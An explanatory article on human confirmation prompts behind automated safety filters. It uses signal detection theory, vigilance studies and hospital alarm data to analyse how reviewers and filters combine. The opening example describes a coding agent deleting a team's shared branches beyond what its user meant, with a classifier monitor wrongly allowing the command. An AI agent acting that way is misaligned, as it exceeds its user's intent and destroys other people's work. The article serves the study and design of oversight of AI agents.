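# Human confirmation of prompts behind automated safety filters

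## What happens between a filter, a prompt and a person

Human confirmation behind an automated filter is a safety arrangement with two checks in a row. The upstream filter is software that first examines every item, such as a computer command, prescription, suitcase or email, and passes, blocks or flags it. A reviewer, who may be a trained professional or an ordinary user, then approves or rejects what is left. The request to approve or reject one item is the confirmation prompt.

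If one checker finds 70% of the faults and an equally good colleague checks again independently, together they should find 91%, because only 9% (30% of 30%) gets past both. Cymek (2024), in *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, gives this calculation for human inspectors and adds that people who repeat each other's checks are rarely independent. The same caution applies when the first checker is software, because the filter determines which items the person sees and the person usually knows the filter is there.

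### One command, step by step

In one example, a developer types "clean up old branches" into a coding agent, a program in which a language model writes and runs commands on her computer. She means the stale branches, or parallel versions of a project's code, on her own machine. The example is based on an incident in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an account of the company's own coding agent.

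1. The agent lists the branches on the team's shared server, picks those whose names match a pattern, and issues a command to delete them.
2. The program around the agent holds the command and applies fixed rules. Some commands it always refuses. Others, such as reading a file, it always lets through.
3. A classifier, here a second model that judges commands, receives the command together with the developer's request. If it blocks the command, the refusal goes back to the agent and the developer sees no prompt.
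4. If the classifier allows the command, a prompt appears with the text of the command and a choice of yes or no.
5. The developer answers. If she says yes, the branches disappear for the whole team.

Anthropic lists this deletion among the commands that its classifier should block, but the classifier might mistakenly treat "clean up" as permission. The developer then sees a line of code and two buttons. She may know that a classifier is running, but nothing on the screen shows that it misjudged this command, which looks much like the forty harmless ones she approved that morning.

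Products vary the order. In Anthropic's kit for developers building their own agents, automated checks run first, and a function that can ask a person comes last. In Claude Code's auto mode, the classifier replaces the person for routine actions.

The arrangement is much older than coding agents. A hospital's ordering software checks a new prescription against the patient's allergies and other drugs, and if an alert comes up, the doctor confirms or withdraws the order. At an airport, software marks suspicious shapes on an X-ray image and a screener decides which bags to open. A mail server discards most junk and fraud, and the recipient decides whether to click links in the messages that get through.

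### Three designs

These systems differ in which items reach the person, and therefore in what the person can infer from the mere fact of a prompt.

In a blocking design, the filter removes what it classes as dangerous and the person sees the rest. The coding example works this way, and so does an inbox behind a spam filter. Every item the reviewer sees has passed the filter, so the fact that an item passed does not help to tell it from the others. Unless the system reports the blocked items, the reviewer does not see what the filter catches, and learns how good it is only by recognising dangerous items that it missed.

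A clearing design reverses this by letting through whatever looks safe and showing the person only the doubtful items. Drug-order alerts work this way. Most prescriptions go through without an alert, and the doctor is told only about the few that match a rule. A prompt now means that the filter found a possible problem or could not rule one out. The reviewer quickly becomes familiar with the filter's false alarms but never sees the dangerous items it wrongly clears.

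In a labelling design, the person sees every item along with the filter's verdict on it. Examples are X-ray aids that outline suspicious shapes and mail programs that put a warning banner on some messages. Only this design lets the reviewer observe both kinds of error, items wrongly flagged and items wrongly passed. However, the filter doesn't reduce the number of items to review, and the reviewer sees its verdict before forming his own. Research on double checks by two people distinguishes open second checks, in which the second checker sees the first verdict, from blinded ones, in which he doesn't. A labelling design is open, while a blocking design is in between, because the screen doesn't show the verdict but the reviewer can work it out.

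Many systems mix the designs. Anthropic's Claude Code checks its permission rules in the order deny, ask, allow and applies the first match, so it can block some commands, ask the user to confirm others and allow the rest.

### Counting a checker's successes and errors

Any checker, whether a filter or a person, can be right in two ways and wrong in two ways. The standard terms for these come from signal detection theory, a mathematical account of decisions under uncertainty. *Beyond detection rate* (Skinner and Giesbrecht, 2025) gives a short primer on the theory. As an invented example, suppose that 1,000 commands reach a checker and 10 of them are dangerous.

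| | Checker stops it | Checker lets it through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 7 (hits) | 3 (misses) | 10 |
| Safe | 50 (false alarms) | 940 (correct rejections) | 990 |
| Total | 57 | 943 | 1,000 |

A "correct rejection" is a safe item that goes ahead, so called because the checker has rejected the idea that it is dangerous. The base rate is the share of items reaching the checker that are dangerous, here 1%. In breast cancer screening, Cymek puts it at 3 to 5 cancers per 1,000 cases. The catch rate is the share of dangerous items that the checker stops, here 7 in 10, or 70%. The false alarm rate is the share of safe items that the checker stops, here 50 in 990, or about 5%. When the checker is a person answering prompts, the approval rate is the share of all prompts that the person approves, here 94.3%.

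The approval rate is the easiest of these measures to collect and the least informative. A reviewer who stopped 57 commands at random would have the same 94.3% approval rate and would catch, on average, fewer than one of the ten dangerous ones. Anthropic's report that Claude Code users accept 93% of prompts is therefore consistent both with careful users who see mostly harmless commands and with users who no longer read the prompts. Measuring a catch rate requires knowing which commands were dangerous. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Willison, 2026) relays one such result from Anthropic, in which 13.6% of 1,053 paid testers refused a dangerous command planted in the test.

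A catch rate in turn mixes two things. Sensitivity is how well the checker tells dangerous items from safe ones. The response criterion is how much evidence of danger the checker demands before stopping an item. The theory supposes that every item presents some amount of evidence, and that dangerous items present more on average, but that the two bell curves overlap. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the peaks in standard deviations. The criterion, written c, is the point beyond which the checker stops the item, measured from midway between the peaks. If H is the catch rate, F the false alarm rate, and z the function that turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, then

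d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

For the table, z(H) is 0.52 and z(F) is −1.64, which gives a d′ of about 2.16 and a c of about 0.56.

Suppose the catch rate now falls from 70% to 44%. If false alarms also fell, from 50 to about 10, the checker can still tell danger from safety as well as before but requires more evidence before rejecting a prompt: d′ is unchanged and c has risen to about 1.24. If false alarms stayed at 50, d′ has dropped to about 1.5. Anyone trying to fix the check needs to know which happened, because new instructions or rewards can change a reviewer's criterion but will do little to help a reviewer who can no longer see the difference. Skinner and Giesbrecht argue on these grounds that a detection rate alone cannot explain why people miss things. They also point out that if false alarms start near zero, they have no room to fall, and the two explanations become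 impossible to separate. This problem applies to reviewers who almost never reject anything.

Filters also have a criterion, which their makers choose. Anthropic, for instance, instructs the fast first stage of its classifier to err towards blocking.

### Acting on alarms and trusting silence

A person who works with a warning system has to decide what to do when it sounds and when it doesn't. Meyer, in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*, named these two responses compliance and reliance, and the field still uses those terms. Compliance is acting when the system raises an alarm, and reliance is not checking for oneself while it is silent.

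How far a person should comply with a filter's alarms depends on what share of them are genuine, and how far they should rely on its silences depends on what share of those are safe. If the table above is the record of a filter, 7 of its 57 alarms (12%) are genuine and 940 of its 943 silences (99.7%) are safe. A sensible person would doubt any single alarm and mostly believe the silences. But if a missed danger is ruinous, a 12% chance is reason enough to look, and three dangers in 943 silences may be far too many. People also do not keep the two responses fully separate. In several laboratory experiments, false alarms made participants trust the silences less as well.

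The distinction helps to locate the weak point of each design. In a clearing design, every prompt is an alarm, so the worry is that people will stop complying with alarms. In a blocking design, the reviewer sees only cases where the filter raised no alarm, so the risk depends on how much of their own checking they have left to the filter. A labelling design is open to both problems.

### Why attention fails

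Suppose the developer approves the deletion of the shared branches without reading the prompt. This could happen for several quite different reasons, which people often lump together as "fatigue".

The person answering a prompt may have already answered hundreds that needed no action. Exposure to many needless alarms causes alarm fatigue, in which people respond more slowly, less often or less carefully. Alarm fatigue is best known from hospital monitors.

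Habituation is a weakening of the response to a stimulus, caused by repetition. Even if every prompt concerned a real danger, a person would pay less attention to the same box in the same corner of the screen the hundredth time it appeared than the first.

Automation complacency develops when a filter has been right for so long that the reviewer checks it less than its actual failure rate warrants. Experimenters have produced this pattern in the laboratory with simulated automation. Checking a very reliable filter only now and then may be reasonable, so calling a reviewer complacent requires saying how much checking would have been right.

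When people watch for rare events for a long time, they detect fewer of them as time passes. This is called the vigilance decrement. Time on watch causes it, and it occurs even without a filter. Rarity has a separate effect, called the low-prevalence effect, in which people searching for targets miss a larger share of them when targets are rare.

Reviewers' clicks alone can't show whether the problem is alarm fatigue, habituation, the vigilance decrement or complacency. Wang and Pinto (2023), in *Survey of Human Models for Verification of Human-Machine Systems*, list vigilance and complacency as separate hidden states of a human operator, but concede that states such as vigilance are hard to define precisely or measure directly. The distinction still matters because the remedies differ. Fewer needless prompts should help with alarm fatigue, changing how prompts look should help with habituation,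 and rest should help with the vigilance decrement. A remedy for one problem can also worsen another, because a better filter sends fewer needless prompts but gives the reviewer more reason to stop checking.

### Mackworth's clock and Bainbridge's ironies

The experimental work began in 1943, when the psychologist Norman Mackworth received a commission to find out why British airmen were missing German submarines on their airborne radar, as *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* recounts. Shalev's *Mackworth's clock is still ticking* describes the clock test Mackworth built. A pointer moved round a blank white face in equal steps, one a second, but skipped a step 12 times in 20 minutes. Participants had to report the skips. In sessions of up to two hours, they missed many more skips after the first half hour, and their performance stayed low. A 30-minute break restored it fully. A telephone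 message after an hour urging more effort raised it sharply, but telling participants in advance to be on high alert for a supposed danger period had no effect.

Researchers still disagree about what exactly declines. Klein and Feltmate (2025), in *The vigilance decrement*, trace the disagreement to 1963, when one team attributed changes over a watch to a stricter criterion for reporting a signal and another found a loss of sensitivity. They add that people may simply stop looking for a while, which lowers both hits and false alarms and can be mistaken for either a stricter criterion or a loss of sensitivity.

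In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge used this finding to criticize how engineers were automating chemical plants and flight decks. Designers regard the operator as unreliable, so they automate what they can and leave the operator the rest, which includes watching the automation. Bainbridge argued that people cannot do this well. Citing Mackworth, she wrote that a person can effectively watch a source on which very little happens for only about half an hour. An automatic alarm must therefore watch for unlikely faults, and she then asked "who notices when the alarm system is not working properly". The operator won't, because operators do not monitor equipment that has run acceptably for a long time. Requiring them to keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

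Her second argument is that the operator has to judge whether the computer is working properly, even though it was installed because it does the job better than he does. He cannot follow its decisions in real time, so he can only judge whether they look acceptable. And if the computer is there because human judgement was not good enough, it is unclear why that judgement should prevail when the two disagree.

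Bainbridge's paper is a short argument based on other people's studies, with no experiment of its own. Its half-hour limit applies to continuous watching, whereas a confirmation prompt interrupts people and requires an answer. Klein and Feltmate list interruptions as one of the things that reduce the decline in vigilance. The limit therefore fits a reviewer working through a long queue better than a developer who gets a prompt every ten minutes. The point about equipment with a long good record does not depend on the half-hour limit and applies to both.

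## Working out what the filter leaves for the person to catch

Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, offered a way to calculate how well an operator and an automatic alarm do together, which Bainbridge had not quantified two years earlier. They modelled factories, cockpits and power-plant control rooms in which an automated monitor raises an alarm and an operator then examines the data and confirms or rejects the alarm. In the model, the monitor and the operator both rely on noisy evidence, and some of the noise is common to both, so they sometimes make the same mistakes.

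Engineers usually set an alarm's criterion where the alarm performs best by itself. Sorkin and Woods showed that this is not the best setting for the alarm and operator as a pair, because the pair's results depend heavily on how the setting interacts with the operator's way of checking. Wickens and Colcombe, in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display*, write that this analysis implies the pair can outperform the operator alone only if the alarm's false alarm rate is fairly low. But in their own experiments, where student pilots watched for traffic conflicts while doing a tracking task, an alert that gave four false alarms for every miss led to better results than one that made the two errors equally often. No setting suits every pair, so someone has to work out the best one for each system.

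### How the two catch rates combine

In Sorkin and Woods's arrangement, the operator looks only at what the alarm has flagged, as in a clearing design. The pair stops a danger only if the alarm flags it and the operator then confirms it. If f is the filter's catch rate and h the person's, the pair catches

f × h

which can never be more than f. In a blocking design, the pair misses a danger only if both miss it. The filter catches f, the person sees the remaining 1 − f and catches a share h of that, and together they catch

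f + (1 − f)h

This calculation gives Cymek's 91% (0.7 + 0.3 × 0.7). The result can never be less than f, so adding a reviewer does not reduce the number of dangers stopped. Adding a filter to an existing reviewer can reduce it, however, because h depends on the filter as well as the person. It is the reviewer's catch rate on the items this filter passed, when the reviewer knows that the filter ran.

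h may differ from what the same person would catch unaided for several reasons. The remaining dangers may be harder to recognise, if the things that fool the filter also fool people. The reviewer may look less carefully. The remaining dangers are also rarer, which ought to change the reviewer's criterion even if they look as carefully as before. Only observation can show how much the first two reasons matter in a given system, but the effect of rarity on an ideal reviewer can be calculated.

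Suppose a coding agent proposes 10,000 actions, of which 100 are dangerous. The filter stops 90 of the dangerous ones and, by mistake, 1% of the 9,900 safe ones, which is 99. The reviewer gets 9,811 prompts, 10 of them for dangerous actions. The base rate has fallen from 1% to about 0.1%. (Had the same filter run in a clearing design, the reviewer would have seen the 189 stopped actions instead, and nearly half of those are dangerous.)

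### The best criterion for a rare danger

A reviewer who wants to keep total harm down should stop an action when the expected harm of allowing it is greater than that of stopping it. The two possible errors are a miss and a false rejection (listed as a false alarm in the earlier table), which causes some delay and annoyance.

Let p be the base rate. The evidence that an action presents is more or less typical of dangerous actions, and the height of the "dangerous" bell curve at that point, divided by the height of the "safe" one, gives the strength of the evidence as a ratio. The expected cost of letting the action through is proportional to p × (height of the dangerous curve) × (cost of a miss). The expected cost of stopping it is proportional to (1 − p) × (height of the safe curve) × (cost of a false rejection). The first exceeds the second when the ratio of the heights is greater than

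β = ((1 − p)/p) × (cost of a false rejection / cost of a miss)

Rare dangers push β up, so the reviewer should demand stronger evidence before stopping anything, and costly misses push it down. Lynn and Barrett (2014), in *"Utilizing" Signal Detection Theory*, a tutorial for psychologists, give this formula in terms of payoffs and trace it to work from 1954. They also give the step from β to the criterion c of the previous section. For two bell curves of equal width,

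c = ln β / d′

where ln is the natural logarithm. The catch rate is then Φ(d′/2 − c) and the false alarm rate Φ(−d′/2 − c), where Φ turns a position on the standard bell curve back into a proportion.

Now take a reviewer with a sensitivity d′ of 2, and let a miss be 100 times as costly as a false rejection.

| | No filter | Behind the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous actions among those reviewed | 100 of 10,000 | 10 of 9,811 |
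| β | 0.99 | 9.8 |
| Best criterion, c | about 0 | 1.14 |
| Catch rate | 84% | 44% |
| False alarm rate | 16% | 1.6% |

The reviewer's best catch rate has almost halved, from 84% to 44%, although the reviewer pays as much attention as before and distinguishes dangerous actions from safe ones equally well. The filter catches 90 of the 100 dangerous actions and the reviewer catches 4.4 of the remaining 10, for a total of about 94. The formula with a constant h of 84% would have given about 98.

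If the reviewer had kept to the old criterion, they would have caught four more dangerous actions but also stopped about 1,400 more safe ones. The calculation assumes that one miss is as bad as 100 false rejections, so catching those four would justify only 400. If the system's designer thinks that catching them is worth the extra false rejections, then a miss is worse than 100 false rejections and the calculation needs a different ratio.

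Because c is ln β divided by d′, the filter lowers catch rates most for reviewers who have trouble telling dangerous actions from safe ones. With a d′ of 1, the best catch rate falls from about 70% to 4%, since a reviewer with such poor evidence does best to approve nearly everything. With a d′ of 3, it falls only from 93% to 77%. A prompt that makes dangerous actions easier to recognise therefore raises the catch rate in two ways, by improving discrimination and by letting the reviewer use a less strict criterion. If the dangers that get past the filter are also the ones that are hard for people to see, the 44% is too high.

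### Whether people behave like this

People move their criteria in the direction the formula requires. In an experiment that Lynn and Barrett reanalysed, participants earned points for good decisions about whether faces were angry. Among 75 participants who saw fewer angry faces than non-angry ones, those with lower sensitivity used stricter criteria (a correlation of −0.48), and those closer to the optimal line earned more points.

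But the shift is usually too small. *Type-1 and type-2 decisions feature computational noise of similar magnitude* tested criterion shifts in five conditions, with around 200 participants in each. In every condition, people shifted significantly, but less than would have earned them the most. *Identifying Inefficient Strategies in Automation-Aided Signal Detection* (2022) describes earlier research suggesting that people who work with an automated aid also shift too little in the direction of its verdict. A reviewer behind a filter who shifts too little would catch more than 44% of what is left, but would also make more false rejections.

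There is also a bias in the other direction. Lynn and Barrett cite findings that people adjust more readily to how common targets are than to how serious errors are. In this example, the rarity of dangerous actions pushes the criterion up, and it stays low only because a miss counts as a hundred times as bad as a false alarm. A reviewer who responded to rarity but ignored the seriousness of errors would catch about 10% of the dangerous actions without the filter and fewer than 1% behind it. The 44% therefore applies to an ideal reviewer, and real reviewers may catch more or less.

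### When adding a filter makes things worse

Suppose the filter never rejects anything, perhaps because somebody switched it off or because its rules don't cover the commands this agent issues. The reviewer still believes it removes 90% of the dangers, and in a blocking design nothing on the screen shows otherwise.

The reviewer's only mistake is to believe what the system's makers said about the filter, and so to apply the criterion that would suit a base rate of 0.1% to a stream in which the base rate is still 1%. The catch rate is 44% of all 100 dangerous actions, compared with 84% without any filter. The stricter criterion avoids about 1,400 false rejections, but the 40 extra misses do as much harm as 4,000 false rejections.

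A filter doesn't have to be useless to do this kind of damage. Let h0 be the person's catch rate without the filter and h1 the catch rate with it. The pair does at least as well as the person alone if

f + (1 − f)h1 ≥ h0

Taking h1 from both sides gives f(1 − h1) ≥ h0 − h1, and so

f ≥ (h0 − h1)/(1 − h1)

With 84% and 44%, the right-hand side is 0.40/0.56, or about 71%. If people believe a filter catches 90% of dangerous actions, it must actually catch more than about 71% of them, or the system will stop fewer than it did without the filter.

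| What the filter really catches | What the reviewer believes | Filter stops | Person stops | Total of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | No filter | 0 | 84 | 84 |
| 90% | 90% | 90 | 4 | 94 |
| 50% | 90% | 50 | 22 | 72 |
| 50% | 50% | 50 | 37 | 87 |
| Nothing | 90% | 0 | 44 | 44 |

The two rows for the 50% filter differ only in what the reviewer believes. A reviewer who knows that the filter misses half the dangers sets a lower threshold for rejecting an action and catches about three-quarters of what is left, so the two together do better than the reviewer alone. In this example, that holds for a filter of any strength, as long as the reviewer knows roughly how strong it is. Because the harm comes from overrating the filter, it is worth measuring its catch rate on the actions the system really handles, even if the result is embarrassing.

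The break-even condition works equally well with measured rates, because it does not depend on signal detection theory or on why h1 is lower than h0. If people stop checking altogether once a filter is in place, h1 is zero and the condition becomes f ≥ h0, meaning that the filter alone must catch at least as much as the person used to. If they check exactly as well as before, any filter that catches anything is a gain. The condition leaves out false rejections, and a team might reasonably accept a few more misses in return for far fewer interruptions. But it should make that trade knowingly and not describe the filter as an extra layer of safety.

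### Why the approval rate reveals so little

At a base rate of 1%, a reviewer who stops every dangerous action and no safe one approves 99% of prompts. Behind the 90% filter, the same reviewer approves 99.9%.

The approval rate also doesn't show whether the filter works, because it is nearly the same with a working filter as with one that removes nothing. The ideal reviewer behind the filter that really removes 90% of the dangers approves 98.3% of prompts, and about 6 dangerous actions get past both filter and reviewer. The reviewer behind the filter that removes nothing approves 98.0%, and 56 get through.

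Scoring reviewers by the share of correct answers is no better. Someone who approves all 10,000 unfiltered actions without looking is right 99% of the time. The ideal reviewer, who stops 84 of the dangerous ones and nearly 1,600 safe ones, is right only 84% of the time but does far less damage. Lynn and Barrett found the same conflict in a condition with 67 participants, where misses were penalized most. Those who were readier to call a face angry were less accurate but earned more points.

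Without a filter, a reviewer with a d′ of 2 should therefore reject about one prompt in six, which few organisations would tolerate. An organisation that expects its reviewers to reject far fewer has in effect decided that a miss is not very serious, or is relying on them to be much more discerning than this one.

### When it makes sense not to look

The analysis so far assumes that looking at a prompt takes no time. Suppose now that each false rejection wastes two minutes and each miss wastes 100 times as much, or 200 minutes.

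When the filter is working, a person who approves everything unread lets 10 dangerous actions through, which is as bad as 1,000 false rejections. The ideal reviewer lets between five and six through and wrongly stops 158 safe ones, which is as bad as about 714 false rejections. Reading the prompts therefore saves the equivalent of 286 false rejections over 9,811 prompts, or about 3.5 seconds per prompt. If reading and understanding a command takes ten seconds, reading them all takes more time than it saves. Without the filter, the same calculation gives about 82 seconds per prompt, so reading is clearly worthwhile.

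Someone who skips the check behind a good filter may therefore be acting sensibly, since the filter and reviewer together still catch 90 of the 100 dangerous actions instead of 94. A reviewer who believes the same thing about a filter that never rejects anything will skip the check for the same reasons, and together they will catch none.

Herley (2009), a researcher at Microsoft, made a general argument of this kind about computer security in *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities*. He argued that users are right to reject much of the advice experts give them, such as choosing strong passwords and heeding warnings about website certificates, because the effort of following it far outweighs the harm from the attacks it prevents. Experts had complained that users ignored this advice out of laziness.

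Whether a choice is "rational" depends on whose losses are included. The developer who approves a deletion saves herself ten seconds, but the whole team loses its branches. Suppose she feels only a tenth of the damage. A miss is then 10 times as bad for her as a false rejection, instead of 100, so β rises tenfold and her criterion shifts as much as it did with the filter. The catch rate that is best for her is 44% with no filter and about 10% behind the 90% filter. Telling her to be more careful doesn't change the odds or her share of the loss.

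The argument also bears on the word "complacency". Aerossurance's *Complacency*, a critique of the term's use in accident investigation, quotes the researchers Moray and Inagaki, who objected in 2000 that using the word blames operators for failing to detect signals. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* sets a standard for judging complacency in a flight simulation with several tasks, one of them automated, by assigning penalties to the ways participants divide their attention. By this standard, people in earlier data who had constantly reliable automation were the less efficient monitors, although they became more efficient with time. The best strategy in the model was the same however reliable the automation was, so greater reliability did not justify fewer checks. The result of such a calculation depends a good deal on which penalties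 it includes.

*When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2026) calculates when checking an AI agent's work is worth the user's time. Its model covers multi-step tasks in which one wrong step spoils all the later ones. Each check takes the user a few seconds, but postponing it risks a longer search for the first mistake and more steps for the agent to redo. An algorithm works backwards from the end of the task to find the schedule of checks with the lowest expected total time. In a five-step example, the agent has a 70% chance of getting each of the first two steps right and does better on the rest. The resulting schedule has the user check after each of the first three steps, and then not again until the end.

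The researchers tested this with 48 people, who supervised simulated agents in online shopping, image editing and a cooking game. Tasks took 13.5% less time than when people checked only at the end, and 81% of participants preferred the intermediate checks. In a preliminary study, eight participants were content with fewer checks when the agent was accurate, and one said of checking every step, "I'd rather do it myself".

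Two of the model's assumptions keep these schedules from applying directly to safety prompts. The first is that a user who looks will see whether the work is right, which amounts to setting h at 100%. In the preliminary study, participants failed to find an existing error in 5 of 40 trials. The second is that an error can be measured by the time spent diagnosing, correcting and redoing the work. That suits a wrong item in a shopping basket, but it leaves out actions that nobody can undo, where a miss can be serious enough to justify reading a prompt that is almost certainly harmless.

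## Estimating what many needless prompts do to attention

There is a large record of how hospital staff respond to alarms from patient monitors, most of which are harmless. A bedside monitor tracks a patient's heart rhythm, breathing, blood pressure and blood oxygen, and raises an alarm when a reading crosses a limit or the software detects a dangerous rhythm. A nurse then decides whether to check on the patient. The arrangement is a clearing design, and ignoring an alarm is much like approving a prompt without reading it.

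### How many alarms there are and how many matter

Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014), in *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, stored every alarm from five adult intensive care units in San Francisco for 31 days. The 461 patients set off 381,560 audible alarms, or 187 per bed per day. Four nurse scientists checked 12,671 alarms for six heart rhythm disturbances against the recorded traces and found that 88.8% were false. The false alarm rate varied widely by alarm type, with 32% for ventricular fibrillation, in which the heart quivers and stops pumping, and 97% for one kind of abnormally slow rhythm.

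An alarm can also be true and need no action. Ventricular tachycardia is a fast, abnormal heart rhythm. Under the guideline the researchers used, it doesn't call for drug treatment in hospital if it lasts less than 30 seconds. Excluding one patient whose implanted device corrected the rhythm, they counted 168 true alarms for it, of which only 12 lasted 30 seconds or more. Those 12 came from six patients, five of whom died.

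In *Association Between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time* (2015), Bonafide, Lin and colleagues separated false alarms from accurate but needless ones at a children's hospital. They called an alarm valid if it correctly described the patient's state, and actionable if it also led, or should have led, to treatment or a consultation. In intensive care, 76% of alarms about the patient's condition were valid but only 13% were actionable. On an ordinary ward, 39% were valid and 1% actionable. Perfect sensors would therefore have removed only about 28% of the needless alarms in intensive care. The rest were accurate but not actionable, and removing them would require changing the alarm limits or waiting a few seconds before sounding the alarm.

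Published counts differ widely, partly because researchers count different things. Drew and colleagues' figure of 187 covers only alarms that made a sound. The same beds produced 2,558,760 alarms that month, or about 1,250 per occupied bed per day, when silent on-screen messages are included. *The influence of patient characteristics on the alarm rate* (Sinno, Shay and colleagues, 2022) reports a median of 119 alarms per patient per day in eight Berlin intensive care units, but excludes technical alarms, such as those for a disconnected sensor. In *Clinical Alarms in intensive care* (Bridi, Louro and da Silva, 2014), observers in a Brazilian coronary unit counted 426 alarms at five beds in 40 hours, or about 50 per bed per day. That unit was quieter partly because many alarms were off. In the daytime, only 20% of the patients had a working alarm for irregular heart rhythm.

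A few patients can also produce a large share of the alarms. In Berlin, the daily number of alarms ranged from 1 to 9,438. In San Francisco, one patient set off 45% of the alarms that the nurse scientists checked. Another patient's heart rate hovered around the default limit, nobody changed the setting, and the monitor produced 211 alarms an hour for six days.

Estimates of the share of false alarms are no more stable. The well-known 88.8% covers six types of alarm that made up about 3% of the audible total. *Detecting False Alarms by Analyzing Alarm-Context Information* (Fernandes, Miles and Lucena, 2020) cites an older count from a children's intensive care unit in which 68% of alarms were false, 26% came from staff handling the patient and 5% led to a change in treatment. The false alarm share in that count is 68%, or 94% if it includes the alarms caused by handling. Figures also change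 as authors repeat them. *Impact of Alarm Fatigue on the Work of Nurses* (Lewandowska, Weisbrot and colleagues, 2020) gives 150 to 400 alarms per patient per shift, while *Improving the Safety, Effectiveness, and Efficiency of Clinical Alarm Systems* (Sowan, Staggers and colleagues, 2021) gives the same range per day.

According to all these sources, most alarms need no action. But before comparing a prompt system with a hospital ward, a designer has to find out which alarms a figure includes and what "false" means in that source.

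### Whether nurses respond more slowly

Much of the evidence that frequent needless prompts harm attention is self-reported by nurses. Lewandowska and colleagues reviewed seven survey or interview studies with 389 nurses. The nurses found alarms burdensome and said that false ones reduced their trust. Learning whether nurses also act differently requires timing their responses.

Bonafide and colleagues filmed 36 nurses caring for 40 children, for 210 hours in all, and measured how long a nurse took to enter the room or look in after a potentially critical alarm sounded with no clinician there. The median was 3.3 minutes in intensive care and 9.8 minutes on the ward. They sorted the alarms by how many needless ones the same patient had set off in the previous two hours (under 30, 30 to 79, or 80 or more). Response times rose from each group to the next in both settings, and the increase is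 unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.001 in intensive care and p = 0.009 on the ward).

Other causes could produce the same pattern. The sample was too small to adjust for how busy a nurse was or how ill the child was, and a child who sets off 80 alarms in two hours may keep a nurse busy in other ways. The researchers also deliberately approached nurses whose patients set off the most alarms. And because they counted alarms from the same patient, a slow response might mean that the nurse had correctly learned that this child often kicks the sensor off, which it would be misleading to call alarm fatigue.

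The group's larger 2017 study did adjust for several causes at once. It used 551 hours of video of 38 nurses and 100 patients at the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia, according to the hospital. This time, the number of needless alarms in the previous two hours made no difference to response times, as Healio's *Nurse response time to alarms varies based on intuition* (2017) reports. HealthExec's *Nurse response times vary with pediatric monitor alarms* gives response times of 1.2 minutes for alarms about a lethal heart rhythm and 10.4 minutes for the rest. It also says that response times grew by 15% with every hour of the shift, which more than doubles them in six hours. Nurses answered the alarms that needed action in under a minute on average, according to the hospital.

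The second study is the better test, and it weakens the evidence from the first. The researchers suggested that years of exposure to needless alarms may matter more than the last two hours. This is possible, but comparing nurses who have all had years of exposure can't show it.

*Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department*, a Swedish study by Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues (2025), analysed 396,011 alarms from three emergency departments and found that response times to high-severity alarms rose little as alarms became more frequent. Staff typically confirmed a high-severity alarm in 11 seconds and a low-severity one in 132 seconds. A one-second delay took 128 additional alarms an hour for high-severity alarms, but only 4.8 for low-severity ones. On those estimates, 100 more alarms an hour would add less than one second to the high-severity response and about 21 seconds to the low-severity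 one. Hours with more alarms probably also have more patients, so even these delays may not be due to the alarms.

### Overridden drug alerts

Prescription alerts are closer to a confirmation prompt, because the doctor has to answer before the order goes through. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, cite override rates of 49% to 96%, where overriding an alert means going ahead with the order anyway.

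An override rate, like any approval rate, doesn't show whether a doctor knew that the patient had taken both drugs safely for years or clicked without reading. Finding out requires a review of patients' records, which Nanji, Slight and colleagues carried out for *Overrides of medication-related clinical decision support alerts in outpatients* (2014). Doctors overrode about 53% of alerts, and reviewers judged an average of 53% of those overrides appropriate. If that average held for all overrides, doctors inappropriately overrode about a quarter of all alerts. The share judged appropriate ranged from 92% for allergy alerts to 12% for alerts about patients with poor kidney function. The high override rate for allergy alerts therefore mainly reflects poor alerts, while the overrides of kidney alerts should worry a hospital.

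Ancker and colleagues compared two possible explanations for why clinicians override alerts. The first, cognitive overload, is that people get too many uninformative alerts while doing complicated work. The second, desensitization, is that the same alert loses its effect through repetition. They used three and a half years of records from 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York. The records included about 1.27 million reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations, and 326,000 alerts about drug interactions and allergies.

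Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a reminder for each additional reminder they received per visit, and a further 10% less likely for each increase of five percentage points in the share of repeats (the same reminder, to the same clinician, about the same patient, in the same year). The number of patients or visits made no difference.

These two figures apply only to the reminders, though people sometimes quote them as if they described drug alerts. The clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of drug alerts, which left almost no room for a decline. Repeated drug alerts showed a similar association, but after adjustment it was too uncertain to rule out chance. The study also compared clinicians with one another rather than following individuals as their alerts increased. A clinician whose patients have many illnesses gets more reminders, and more of them may be irrelevant. The researchers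 adjusted for the patients' other illnesses but could not check the relevance of the alerts, which numbered over a million.

The figures on repeats could also arise without any loss of attention, because people who have considered a question usually give the same answer again. The chance that a clinician would override a repeated drug alert for the same patient was 99.9% if they had overridden it before and 58% if they had accepted it. Repeats are still wasteful and make up almost a third of drug alerts, but a system can drop most of them by storing the clinician's answer.

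Ancker and colleagues found little support for desensitization. Of six newly introduced reminders, only one showed an early peak in acceptance followed by a fall. That reminder was for flu vaccination, and the fall may have occurred because many patients have already had the injection by late in the season. Six reminders are not many, however, and the paper also cites a trial in which responses to alerts about recruiting patients for research fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks. Repetition also weakens responses to computer security warnings, so designers can't rule out desensitization on the basis of this study.

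Perhaps the most relevant finding is one they cite from a smaller study of warfarin, a blood thinner that interacts with many other drugs. Expert reviewers identified the wrong overrides, and the only factor associated with them was the number of noncritical alerts that appeared at the same time. This links needless prompts to mistakes, while most studies link them only to delays or refusals.

### Cancelled threats and probability matching

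A laboratory experimenter can change the share of false alarms and keep everything else the same, which is hard to do on a hospital ward because alarms, workload and illness rise and fall together.

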